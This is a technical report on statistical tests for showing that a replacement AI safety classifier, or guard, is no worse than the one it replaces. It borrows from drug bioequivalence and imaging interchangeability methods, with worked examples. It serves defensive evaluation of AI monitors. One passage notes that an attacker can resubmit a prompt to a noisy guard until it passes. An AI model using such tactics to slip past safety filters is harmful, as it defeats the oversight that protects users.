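# Statistical methods for showing that a replacement safety classifier behaves like its predecessor

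## Why a replacement needs its own proof

A safety classifier, or guard, is a model that labels the text going into an AI system, coming out of it, or both as harmful or harmless, often with a category such as self-harm or fraud. Companies that run chatbots block or review whatever the guard flags. They eventually replace the guard, usually with a cheaper one, and want to claim that nothing important has changed. Statisticians have worked on such claims for decades, especially for makers of generic drugs, who must show that a copy acts like the original. Much of their method also applies to guards.

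### What a guard does and why operators replace it

Most current guards are language models. In the common design, the guard receives a list of hazards along with the text and returns a verdict and the categories violated (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* lists user messages, completions and full chats as possible inputs. Many guards first compute a score, then flag the text if its score exceeds a threshold.

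A guard adds computing costs to every message it checks. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues report that open guards have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take seconds per request on an ordinary processor, while most of the small substitutes they trained answer in under 28 milliseconds. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that its smallest guard needs about 8 milliseconds and 1 GB of memory, compared with more than 57 milliseconds for the open guards Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, though the timings for those two come from an earlier paper. False alarms are a second reason to switch. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited their use. The new system flags 0.05% and costs less than a fortieth as much as an intermediate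 design.

In this report, the predecessor is the classifier in use and the successor is its proposed replacement. An operator can produce a successor by quantization, distillation, porting or retraining. Quantization stores the model's numbers at lower precision, such as four bits instead of sixteen, as Meta did for Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. Distillation trains a smaller or faster model to imitate a larger one. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a distilled guard that runs 19.4 times faster than the model it was trained to imitate. Porting moves the same model to other hardware or software, and retraining fits it to new data or a new policy. An operator may also have to switch because a hosting company retires the predecessor. On 10 February 2026, Groq emailed its users that it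 was retiring Llama Guard 4 12B and recommended gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in its place.

Any of these steps can change verdicts, including quantization, which touches no training data. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) explained how this happens in reward models, which score responses so that a program can pick the better of two. They treat quantization as random noise with standard deviation σ on the gap *m* between two scores. The preference flips with probability Φ(−|*m*|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is nearly one half when the gap is close to zero and about 2% when the gap is 2σ. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 89% and 100% of the flips had gaps under 2σ. The formula is approximate, and it predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations. Much the same presumably applies to a guard with a threshold,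 with the distance between score and threshold in place of the gap.

### Two errors and one table

A guard's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. A miss may give someone instructions for a weapon, while a false alarm can turn away a nurse who asks about an overdose. The two rates need separate samples because harmful inputs are rare in most traffic, so a guard that flagged nothing would classify nearly all of that traffic correctly.

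To compare two safety classifiers, an operator runs both on the same inputs and counts how often each of the four possible outcomes occurs. The counts below are hypothetical and are used again in later calculations.

**4,000 harmful prompts**

| | Successor flags | Successor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor flags | 3,560 | 88 | 3,648 |
| Predecessor does not flag | 72 | 280 | 352 |
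| Total | 3,632 | 368 | 4,000 |

**20,000 harmless prompts**

| | Successor flags | Successor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor flags | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Predecessor does not flag | 70 | 19,730 | 19,800 |
| Total | 220 | 19,780 | 20,000 |

The predecessor misses 352 of the 4,000 harmful prompts, or 8.8%, and the successor misses 368, or 9.2%. The false-alarm rate on the harmless prompts rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. At a million harmless prompts a day, that increase of 0.1 percentage points means a thousand more are wrongly flagged.

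Of the 4,000 harmful prompts, the successor lets through 88 that its predecessor caught and catches 72 that its predecessor let through. These changes almost cancel in the table's marginal totals, which therefore hide most of them. The disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which the two classifiers give different verdicts, is (88 + 72)/4,000 = 4% on these prompts, ten times the change in the miss rate.

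Gains and losses can cancel almost exactly in practice. When Shewale and colleagues quantized a one-billion-parameter reward model to four bits and tested it on 2,985 pairs of responses, 60 decisions got worse and 59 got better. Accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points, although 4.0% of the decisions changed. They note that such turnover is not damage in itself, but it does mean that the deployed model is no longer the one that was benchmarked.

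### "No significant difference" proves nothing

The standard significance test for paired verdicts is McNemar's, which uses only the inputs on which the classifiers disagree. If the two miss rates were truly equal, each such input would be as likely to count against the successor as against the predecessor, like the toss of a fair coin. In the example,

*z* = (88 − 72)/√(88 + 72) = 16/12.65 ≈ 1.26,

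which gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.21. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. By the usual cut-off of 0.05 the operator may write that there was "no significant difference" in misses, and the sentence would be correct.

A non-significant result is also nearly worthless as evidence of safety. Suppose the operator had tested only 200 harmful prompts, of which the predecessor alone caught 9 and the successor alone caught 3. The miss rate would have risen by three percentage points, but *p* would be about 0.08, which is not significant. Treating a non-significant result as a pass therefore rewards the operator for testing less, since hardly any successor would fail a test with only ten prompts.

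Large samples can mislead in the other direction, by making a small difference statistically significant. If every count in the first table were ten times larger, the split would be 880 against 720. The difference in miss rates would still be 0.4 points, but *p* would drop to about 0.00006. A *p*-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, and someone deciding whether to deploy a guard needs to know the size.

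Lakens (2017) complained in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often take a non-significant result to mean that an effect is absent. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) still count this among the most widespread misreadings in science. In their example, an ordinary test comparing heart rates in two small groups gives *p* = 0.28, which many authors would report as "heart rate did not differ". But if differences of up to three beats per minute count as negligible, these data cannot exclude a larger one, so they do not show that the two groups' heart rates are equivalent.

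A related error appears in work on guards. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that their distilled students "match" the teachers on adversarial text because the confidence intervals overlap. They report macro-F1, a score that combines missed and wrongly assigned cases, averaged over harm categories. On the adversarial prompts, the teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B, scores 0.588 (interval 0.566 to 0.610) and the student with half a billion parameters scores 0.568 (0.545 to 0.590). Overlap between the two intervals cannot establish a match. It is a poor criterion even for detecting a difference, because it ignores that both models were tested on the same prompts.

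By da Cruz Filho and colleagues' own counts, the student misses 1,683 of the benchmark's 5,761 harmful prompts (29.2%) and the teacher misses 1,520 (26.4%). These totals are enough to bound McNemar's test. The models disagree most if they never miss the same prompt, which would give 1,683 + 1,520 = 3,203 disagreements. Even then, *z* is 163/√3,203 ≈ 2.9 and *p* is about 0.004, and any overlap between their misses makes the evidence of a difference stronger. The pooled prompts do include a set on which da Cruz Filho and colleagues concede that the teacher leads. The student also raises fewer false alarms (23 against 29 on 600 harmless prompts), so some of the gap may come from a greater reluctance to flag. But an operator who read "match" and swapped the guards would let through nearly three more harmful prompts in every hundred of this kind.

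### Reversing the burden of proof

The remedy is to assume that the successor is unacceptably worse and require evidence to reject that assumption. Unlike the ordinary test, this approach needs a margin, δ, which is the largest difference that the operator accepts as unimportant. The operator must fix δ before seeing the data, because afterward it is always possible to choose a δ that the result satisfies.

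Let *d* be the successor's miss rate minus the predecessor's. The operator can then try to establish either of two claims.

- Non-inferiority means that the successor is not worse by as much as the margin. The hypothesis to reject is *d* ≥ δ.
- Equivalence means that the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions. There are two hypotheses to reject, *d* ≥ δ and *d* ≤ −δ.

The standard procedure for showing equivalence is two one-sided tests (TOST), one for each hypothesis. The operator may claim equivalence only if both tests reject their hypotheses. Tomek and colleagues point out that running each test at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ.

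With this reversal, a lack of evidence counts against the successor. The 5% error is now the risk of approving a successor that is actually worse by δ or more, which is the error a safety team fears. A small sample gives a wide confidence interval, and the successor fails if that interval crosses the margin. In the example, the observed difference of 0.4 points is below the margin of one percentage point, but the successor passes only if the confidence interval also stays below the margin.

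The new test also works with very large samples. Tomek and colleagues show a case in which a difference is statistically significant but the groups are equivalent, because the difference is real but too small to matter. The tenfold version of the invented table would be another such case if one point is the right margin. Whether it is depends on harm and cost, and a statistical test cannot settle that.

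Most operators need to show only non-inferiority on the miss rate, since a lower miss rate is not itself a problem. They also need to show non-inferiority on the false-alarm rate, because a replacement can lower its miss rate simply by flagging more of everything, and it would then pass a test that measured only misses.

### General quality scores cannot stand in for the comparison

All this takes labelled harmful prompts and some effort, so teams may be tempted to skip it. Teams that compress a language model already run general benchmarks, and if those scores don't change, it seems reasonable to assume that the safety behaviour didn't either.

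Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that supposition on 51 combinations of model and compression level, using six chat models of up to 7 billion parameters. The study tested each combination for output quality (similarity to reference texts, coherence) and safety (refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias, resistance to jailbreaks). Kadadekar labelled a combination "hidden-danger" if quality stayed within 2 points of the uncompressed baseline or improved while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points.

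Nine combinations met that definition and a tenth came close, with refusal rates falling by between 11 and 68 points. The worst was a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, compressed to four bits with GPTQ, whose main quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68. Seven of the eleven combinations that used GPTQ or AWQ, two common four-bit methods, were in the hidden-danger group. None of the combinations at the three mildest levels of compression were. A language model judged the refusals, which is a reason for doubt, but when a second, stronger model relabelled 11,470 items, its labels matched on 89.9% of them and all ten classifications stayed the same.

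Kadadekar also found that all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure "split direction", meaning that the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. This is weak evidence that the relation differs between models, because with only six models, random signs would split in about 97% of pairings. The result is as consistent with no relation as with opposite relations. The argument therefore depends on the hidden-danger cases, which rest on fixed tolerances. Kadadekar states that the study ran no formal TOST.

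Other measurements suggest smaller losses. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), four-bit quantization lowered refusal by an average of 4.2 points across eight small chat models, with a significant drop in three. The results depended partly on the detector used. Two automatic detectors of unsafe behaviour disagreed on the direction of the change in two of the eight models, where the changes were small. A loss of 68 points is therefore probably not typical, but a team that looks only at quality scores cannot tell whether its own model's loss is small or large.

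The other broad comparison, *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), covers pruning (deleting parameters) and distillation as well as quantization. Across 17 pairs of method and model, it correlates the share of general performance retained after compression with the share of each kind of reliability retained. The rank correlations were between 0.73 and 0.90 for truthfulness, robustness and ethics, but −0.04 for safety, which combines jailbreak resistance, refusal of misuse and avoidance of needless refusals.

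A moderate link between performance and safety could still exist. With 17 pairs, an approximate 95% interval around the correlation of −0.04 runs from about −0.5 to 0.45, and the pairs are not independent, since they come from only two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The individual results are more informative, because they include two methods that could not have been ranked on safety from their knowledge scores. GPTQ left Llama with 99.9% of its score on knowledge tests and 84% of its safety score, while one form of pruning cut the knowledge score to 84% and left safety at 101%.

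Both studies tested chat models, which refuse harmful requests as one behaviour among many, and neither tested guards. Because a guard has only one job, its general quality and its safety may well be more closely related, so the size of Kadadekar's losses should not be assumed to apply to guards. But developers rely on summary scores for guards in a similar way. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) report in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* that their guard matches a slower reasoning guard in macro-F1 at 12.9 times the speed. Macro-F1 can stay level while misses rise and false alarms fall, or while performance worsens on one harm category and improves on another, so an operator choosing between those two guards would still have to fill in the two tables.

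## Deciding what must stay the same

In the hypothetical tables, the successor's miss rate is within half a percentage point of its predecessor's, yet the two classifiers disagree on 4% of the harmful prompts. Before choosing a margin, the operator has to decide whether the error rates, the distribution of scores, or the verdict on each prompt must stay the same. Drug regulators argued about the same choice through the 1990s and ended up with a separate test for each option.

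### Average, population and individual bioequivalence

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, but the body may absorb it differently. The maker therefore gives both products to volunteers and takes measurements such as the drug's peak concentration in their blood. The products are bioequivalent if these measurements are similar enough that the products should have essentially the same benefits and risks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described three ways to judge bioequivalence in *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001).

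To show average bioequivalence, the maker runs TOST on the ratio of the two products' average measurements, usually with limits of 80% and 125%. A guard's miss rate and false-alarm rate are averages, so the non-inferiority tests described earlier also compare averages.

Population bioequivalence also compares variability. The FDA takes logarithms of the measurements, then combines the difference in their means with the difference in their total variance, which includes variation between people and between doses in the same person. If the logarithms are normally distributed, their mean and variance determine the whole distribution. The counterpart for a guard is the distribution of its scores. Comparing variance adds nothing for yes-or-no verdicts, because the share of prompts flagged determines their variance. The scores matter if the operator also uses them for something else, such as choosing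 which messages human reviewers see.

Individual bioequivalence concerns patients who already take the original drug. A generic and the original can have identical distributions of absorption across a population even if half the patients absorb more from the generic and half absorb less. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* separates "prescribable" products, which suit a patient new to the drug, from "switchable" ones, which can replace what a patient already takes.

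A company launching a new chatbot needs only a prescribable guard. An operator replacing a guard in a running service may need a switchable one, because other parts of the service have adapted to the old guard's errors. Suppose the operator in the example keeps a block list that catches half of the predecessor's 352 misses, including half of the 280 that the replacement shares. Before the switch, the guard and list together miss 176 of the 4,000 harmful prompts, or 4.4%. After the switch, the list still catches half of the shared misses but none of the replacement's 88 new ones, so 140 + 88 = 228 prompts get through, or 5.7%. The system's miss rate rises by 1.3 percentage points, although the guard's own rate rises by only 0.4.

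### The FDA's individual criterion

To judge whether a patient can switch, one has to know how much that patient's measurements vary when nothing changes. The FDA therefore recommended that each volunteer take both products twice, for example in the order generic, original, generic, original. Its criterion was

(Δ² + *I* + *V*ₜ − *V*ᵣ) / *V*ᵣ ≤ θ.

- Δ is the difference between the two products' mean log measurements.
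- *I* is the subject-by-formulation interaction. *Subject-by-formulation interaction in bioequivalence* (2000) defines it as the extent to which the difference between the products varies from person to person. It is zero if switching shifts everyone by the same amount.
- *V*ₜ and *V*ᵣ are the within-person variances of the generic (the test product) and the original (the reference).
- θ is the limit. The FDA allowed (ln 1.25)² ≈ 0.05 for the means, 0.03 for the interaction and 0.02 for the difference in variances. Dividing the total by 0.2² = 0.04 gives θ ≈ 2.49.

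If *V*ᵣ was below 0.04, the FDA divided by 0.04 instead, because a very consistent original would otherwise make the criterion needlessly strict. The maker had to show with 95% confidence that the result was within the limit.

Average bioequivalence ignores both variances and the interaction, but the interaction alone can affect many patients. The FDA estimates that if *I* is about 0.018, roughly 10% of people have a personal generic-to-original ratio outside 80–125%, even when the two means are identical.

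The numerator has a simple interpretation. It is the average squared distance between a dose of the generic and a dose of the original in the same person, minus the average squared distance between two doses of the original. For a guard, prompts take the place of people and classifiers the place of formulations. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the squared distance between two verdicts is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. Its average is a disagreement rate, so the numerator becomes

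disagreement rate − predecessor's self-disagreement,

where self-disagreement is the rate at which two runs of the same classifier give different verdicts. The interaction *I* is now a prompt-by-classifier interaction, large when the new guard is more likely than the old to flag some prompts and less likely to flag others.

If a guard almost never contradicts itself, the denominator *V*ᵣ is close to zero, and dividing by it would turn a trivial difference into a huge ratio. An operator can avoid this by setting a fixed limit on the difference itself.

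### Why the FDA dropped it

The FDA abandoned the individual criterion in 2003, two years after adopting it. Schall and Endrenyi (2010) explain in *Bioequivalence* that nobody had published a case of a drug that passed the average test and then failed in patients, and that critics called the criterion a theoretical solution to a theoretical problem. Drug companies had objected early. *PhRMA perspective on population and individual bioequivalence* (2000) called the idea reasonable but said no clinical evidence justified the extra burden. Senn (2001), in *Statistical issues in bioequivalance*, argued that regulators first had to clarify what these trials were for, and that individual guidelines might turn out to be unnecessary. *Individual bioequivalence revisited* (2001) defended the criterion, citing several scientific advantages for some products.

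Another objection was that the criterion adds differences in means and variability together. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a review of drugs for which small changes in dose matter, lists this among the reasons that regulators rarely use the criterion. If the generic varies less from dose to dose than the original, *V*ₜ − *V*ᵣ is negative and can cancel a real difference in means. The FDA limited this problem by also requiring the estimated ratio of means to lie within 80–125%. A test of disagreement between guards similarly needs to be paired with separate tests of the two error rates.

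The FDA's draft *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) described the individual approach as "not currently used in the regulatory setting" and the population approach as mainly for certain laboratory studies. The agency's notice of the final version (2026) mentions population bioequivalence but not individual bioequivalence. It also covers methods that scale the limits to the original's variability, an idea that Schall and Endrenyi trace partly to research on individual bioequivalence.

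Only part of the case against the criterion applies to guards. Giving volunteers four doses is expensive, while running a guard a second time takes little computing. Changed verdicts have also been observed in practice: quantizing a reward model changed its decisions on 4.0% of pairs. But an operator still has to say what harm changed verdicts do if the error rates hold steady. The block list gives one operator a concrete reason to limit them, but others may have none.

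### Comparing the predecessor with itself

Radiologists arrived at nearly the same subtraction in a different way. They often want to replace an established scan with a faster one when no surgery or other reference can settle which scan is right. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* (Omoumi and Obuchowski, 2021) recommends interchangeability testing. Researchers measure how often two readers agree when both use the old scan, and then how often they agree when one uses the old scan and the other uses the new one. If the difference between the two rates is small and the kinds of disagreement are similar, the new scan can replace the old.

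Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020) used this method in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* to test a simplified MRI examination of the spine. They subtracted the old–new agreement rate from the old–old rate to get the "individual equivalence index". To calculate its confidence interval, they randomly resampled the patients with replacement 1,000 times and recalculated the index each time.

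Suppose the operator runs the predecessor twice on the 4,000 harmful prompts and 40 verdicts change. The predecessor then agrees with itself on 99% of the prompts. It agrees with the replacement on 96%, so the index is 3 percentage points. This is the excess disagreement, the part beyond the 1 point that the predecessor produces by itself. With 4,000 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the excess is at most about 3.6 points.

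Since these prompts have labels, the operator can also split the excess by direction. Another run of the predecessor would, on average, miss 20 prompts that the first run caught and catch 20 that it missed. The successor has 88 new misses and 72 new catches, an excess of 68 misses and 52 catches. Without this split, a test of disagreement counts improvements the same as losses. A successor that corrected 160 of its predecessor's misses and added no new ones would disagree with it on the same 4% of prompts.

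The difference in miss rates contributes almost nothing to the 3 points, since Δ² is 0.004² = 0.000016. The rest is prompt-by-classifier interaction, unless the successor is noisier than its predecessor. If the successor's self-disagreement were 3%, its extra noise would account for one of the three points. The operator should therefore also run the successor twice. Self-disagreement should be measured separately on the harmless prompts, where the two guards disagree on 120 of 20,000 (0.6%), because the predecessor may be more or less consistent on them than on harmful ones.

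Omoumi and Obuchowski insist that researchers fix the largest acceptable difference in advance. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* set such a limit for an angle measured on two X-ray views of children's hips. Four readers measured every hip twice on both views, at least four weeks apart, and the upper bound on the square root of the index had to fall below three degrees. The same calculation would work for a safety classifier's scores.

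Omoumi and Obuchowski also warn against treating the old test as the truth. The new test often makes the same errors as the old, so its accuracy looks much higher than it is. In the example, the successor fails to flag 88 of the 3,648 harmful prompts that its predecessor flagged, an apparent miss rate of 2.4%, but its actual miss rate is 9.2%. The 72 harmful prompts that only the successor caught would count as false alarms. A developer who scores a distilled guard against its teacher's verdicts makes this mistake.

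A replacement must also be interchangeable with the old test for everything it provides. Radiologists also use one of the spinal sequences to look for bone marrow disease, so a protocol without it must supply that information another way. Likewise, an operator that sends self-harm cases to a crisis team needs the old and new classifiers to agree on categories, not just on flags.

### Where self-disagreement comes from

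A guard with fixed weights and settings may still give different verdicts on the same input, because computers round their results and the order of additions then affects the total. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that such errors accumulate through a language model. The same model can therefore respond differently depending on the hardware, the software framework and the batch, even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token.

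Servers process requests together in groups called batches. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how the software may divide up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that hosted models are inconsistent mainly because load, and therefore batch size, varies. A borderline prompt might therefore pass when the server is quiet and fail when it is busy. *Stochastic CHAOS* also lists GPU models, drivers and library versions as causes, and notes that specially written routines can make outputs identical to the last bit whatever the batch.

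In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan and colleagues ran models in 12 settings that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. The models' answers still varied between settings, though 32-bit arithmetic brought the variation in token probabilities close to zero. According to Kübler and colleagues, Yuan's team saw accuracy deviate by up to 9% in reasoning models without any deliberate change to the model. Kübler and colleagues put the flip rate, the share of benchmark answers that change between right and wrong, at about 10% for typical compressed or accelerated models. They add that flips often occur without any such optimization, so not all of the 10% can be attributed to it.

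These figures come from models that write out answers, where one changed word can alter everything after it. The same can happen in a guard that reasons before its verdict. A guard that computes a single score is probably much steadier, because its verdict changes only if the score is close to the threshold. Suppose rounding noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.01, and 2% of prompts score in each band of width 0.1 near the threshold. A prompt's scores in two runs then differ by 0.011 on average, and the verdict changes for about 0.2% of prompts.

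The operator should measure self-disagreement under production conditions, with the usual mix of machines and load. Two runs in identical batches on one machine may agree perfectly, which would make the successor look worse than it is. An unusually noisy set-up would make it look better than it is.

Training is another source of variation, and usually a larger one. Two training runs with different random seeds produce different models because the seed determines, for example, the order in which a model sees its training data. Fixing the seed does not fully remove this variation, since *Stochastic CHAOS* cites evidence that a new version of the training software can still change the result. To measure the variation, the operator has to train the predecessor at least twice.

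### One model or a training recipe?

In the FDA's recommended design, both doses of a product come from the same manufacturing lot, so *V*ᵣ excludes variation between lots. For a classifier, the counterpart of a lot is a single trained model. An operator could use either that model or its training recipe (the data, code and settings) as the reference, and the choice can decide the outcome. If two models trained from the predecessor's recipe disagree on 5% of harmful prompts, the successor's 4% disagreement is 3 points higher than expected when judged against the deployed model, but 1 point lower than expected when judged against the recipe.

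There is a good argument for comparing the successor with the recipe if the operator retrains every month. Users already live with the turnover between trainings, so a successor that causes no more of it imposes nothing new on them. However, many developers train several models and deploy the best. Their users have had a better guard than the recipe produces on average, and a comparison with the recipe would not detect a decline to that average.

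When a training recipe gives erratic results, the replacement classifier also gets a more generous allowance. Drug regulators accept something similar. Schall and Endrenyi note that a highly variable drug may fail a standard test of equivalence with itself, and that researchers have proposed wider limits for such drugs because most of them are safe over a wide range of doses. There is no comparable reason to tolerate a noisy safety classifier, and an attacker can exploit the noise by submitting the same prompt until it passes. It is sounder to judge error rates against the deployed model in every case. Variation between trainings can help set the allowance for disagreement after retraining, but only up to a cap that the operator fixes beforehand.

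### What to require of each kind of change

A port keeps the same weights, so its scores should match the old ones except for rounding. The operator should compare scores before verdicts, because a faulty port can shift thousands of scores without pushing many across the threshold. The tolerance can be based on how much the predecessor's own scores normally vary between batches on the old platform. If no score moves by more than the tolerance, only prompts with old scores within the tolerance of the threshold can change verdict, so their share is an upper limit on the disagreement rate. With the score distribution assumed above and a tolerance of 0.01, that limit is 0.4%. A few large differences are more worrying than many tiny ones, since they suggest a bug such as truncated input or a wrong prompt template.

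Drug makers learned in the early 1970s that the same dose of the same ingredient can act differently. Schall and Endrenyi describe how a company in Great Britain changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally increased the absorption of its tablets of digoxin, a heart medicine that is poisonous in excess.

Quantization changes the weights slightly, so almost every score may move, and a tolerance meant for rounding error would be too strict. But quantization is still meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and any improvement in individual verdicts is luck. A quantized copy should therefore disagree with its predecessor only slightly more often than the predecessor disagrees with itself across repeated runs. Low disagreement also limits how much error rates can rise. If the two classifiers disagree on 0.5% of harmful prompts, the miss rate cannot have risen by more than 0.5 percentage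 points.

That guarantee requires a sample of harmful prompts. Low disagreement on ordinary traffic is weak evidence because harmful prompts are rare in it. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, an overall disagreement rate of 0.05% could mean that the guards disagree on half of the harmful prompts.

A distilled or retrained guard is a different model, and the developer may have retrained it to change some verdicts. Requiring low disagreement would then block the intended improvements. These guards usually only need to show non-inferiority on both error rates in each slice, which is a group of inputs defined in advance, such as a language or a harm category. Testing by slice is a compromise between the average and individual approaches. The FDA warned that two products may be bioequivalent for most people but not for a small subpopulation. Similarly, if a successor's new misses are all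 in one language, they will raise the miss rate for that language but may barely change the overall rate. The operator should still read the newly missed prompts, because they may share a feature that nobody thought to define as a slice. If a block list or similar component depends on the old verdicts, the operator should also test it together with the new guard.

### Finding changes that nobody announced

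An operator that rents a guard from a hosting company may not know that a replacement has taken place. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a check for this that needs only the model's outputs. The user collects several responses to each of a set of prompts, from both the hosted model and a trusted reference copy. An earlier sample from the same host can also serve as the reference. The test measures similarity by counting the positions at which two responses have the same token, and then computes

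average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the hosted sample − 2 × average similarity between them.

If both samples come from the same model, the expected result is zero. The user can repeatedly shuffle the responses between the two samples and redo the calculation to see how large a value chance could produce.

For one-word verdicts, similarity is agreement, and the formula becomes twice the rate at which the two guards disagree with each other, minus each guard's rate of disagreement with itself. In the example, if each guard disagrees with itself on 1% of harmful prompts, the result is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 points, double the individual equivalence index.

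In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It usually detected fine-tuning after a single pass through the new data, even when that data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave different distributions from Meta's published weights. At a 5% error rate, 31 faithful endpoints would have produced only one or two such results by chance. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different language model would have been. Hosts may quantize or fine-tune a model deliberately, or implement its decoding settings incorrectly, and the test does not distinguish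 between these causes.

The test also cannot certify a replacement. Like McNemar's test, it assumes there is no difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that nothing has changed. It works best as an alarm. The operator saves a set of responses when approving a guard, repeats the test on a schedule, and runs the full comparison of error rates if the result is significant.

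## Setting the margin

Testing a replacement guard for non-inferiority requires one margin for misses and another for false alarms. The one-point margin in the hypothetical example had no justification. Drug regulators have more than thirty years' experience of setting margins, but copying their rules in the example would let a successor pass with anything from a quarter more misses than its predecessor to six times as many.

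### The 80 to 125% rule

The usual limits for average bioequivalence, 80% and 125%, come from regulators' decision that a difference of up to 20% in drug exposure does not matter clinically. Certara, which sells software to drug developers, calls the basis for these limits "arbitrary … sort of". In *Bioequivalence question*, Bonate (1998) asked a pharmacology mailing list for their scientific basis, and a reply from an FDA address quoted the agency's 1992 guidance. The FDA's 2022 draft attributes the limits to "a clinical judgment" that products outside them should not reach the market.

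The upper limit is 125% rather than 120% because the analysis uses logarithms. Since ln 0.80 = −0.223 and ln 1.25 = 0.223, the two limits are equally far from zero, the log ratio for identical products. If a generic delivers 80% as much of the drug as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic, so the conclusion is the same whichever product is the numerator.

The limits apply to the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio, so a generic with an observed ratio close to 80% will normally fail. A generic with an observed ratio of 90% passes if the interval extends 0.10 to either side on the log scale (81% to 99%), but fails if it extends 0.13 (79% to 102%).

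The FDA draft uses a different scale for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient's infection clears. The maker compares the difference between the two success rates with limits that the agency recommends for each product. A guard's verdicts are also yes-or-no outcomes, so the FDA's practice is a reason not to use the 80 to 125% range for them.

### Limits scaled to the original's variability

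A 20% difference is too large for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, for which small changes in dose can cause harm. For highly variable drugs, whose concentration varies greatly from dose to dose in the same person, the usual limits can be impractically strict. Suppose 24 volunteers take each product once and the within-person standard deviation is 0.55 on the log scale. The 90% interval then extends about 0.27 to either side of the observed log ratio, which is more than the usual limit of 0.223, so the generic fails even if the observed ratio is exactly 100%.

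For both kinds of drug, the FDA draft scales the limit to the original's variability. The maker must show with 95% confidence that

(μₜ − μᵣ)² / σᵣ² < θ, where θ = (ln Δ / σ₀)².

Here μₜ and μᵣ are the mean log measurements of the generic and the original, σᵣ is the original's within-person standard deviation, and Δ and σ₀ are constants that the regulator chooses. Taking square roots gives

|μₜ − μᵣ| < σᵣ × ln Δ / σ₀,

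so the permitted difference is proportional to σᵣ.

For highly variable drugs, Δ is 1.25 and σ₀ is 0.25. Scaling begins when σᵣ reaches 0.294, where the limits are 77% to 130%. When σᵣ is 0.5, they are 64% to 156%. The observed ratio must still lie between 80% and 125%.

For the blood thinner warfarin, which has a narrow therapeutic index, the FDA has used Δ = 1/0.9 and σ₀ = 0.10. The limits are then 90% to 111% if σᵣ is 0.10, and 95% to 105% if it is 0.05. A generic of such a drug must also pass the ordinary 80% to 125% test, so scaling can only make the requirement stricter. The maker must also show that the generic's within-person standard deviation is less than 2.5 times the original's.

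Only the stricter version is suitable for guards, because the looser one would allow a wider margin when the training recipe is erratic. If the margin equalled the standard deviation of the miss rate across several trainings of the predecessor, it might be 0.3 percentage points for a stable recipe and 2 points for an erratic one. For a predecessor with a miss rate of 8.8%, a 2-point margin would allow 23% more misses. An operator could even make the test easier on purpose, because it controls how noisy its predecessor is, whereas the maker of a generic drug cannot change the original.

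An operator can avoid this by fixing a margin based on harm and letting the predecessor's variability reduce it but not increase it. A reduced margin makes sense for a port or a quantized copy, where even a harmless loss may point to a fault if it is unusually large.

### Preserving part of the old treatment's effect

A new treatment that is not a copy of an old one needs a different kind of margin. If an effective treatment already exists, giving some patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers compare the new treatment with the old one. To set the margin, they first use earlier trials to estimate M1, the old treatment's effect over placebo, and then choose M2, the largest part of M1 that the new treatment may lose. Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025), in *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives*, note that new treatments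 often have to preserve 50% of the effect.

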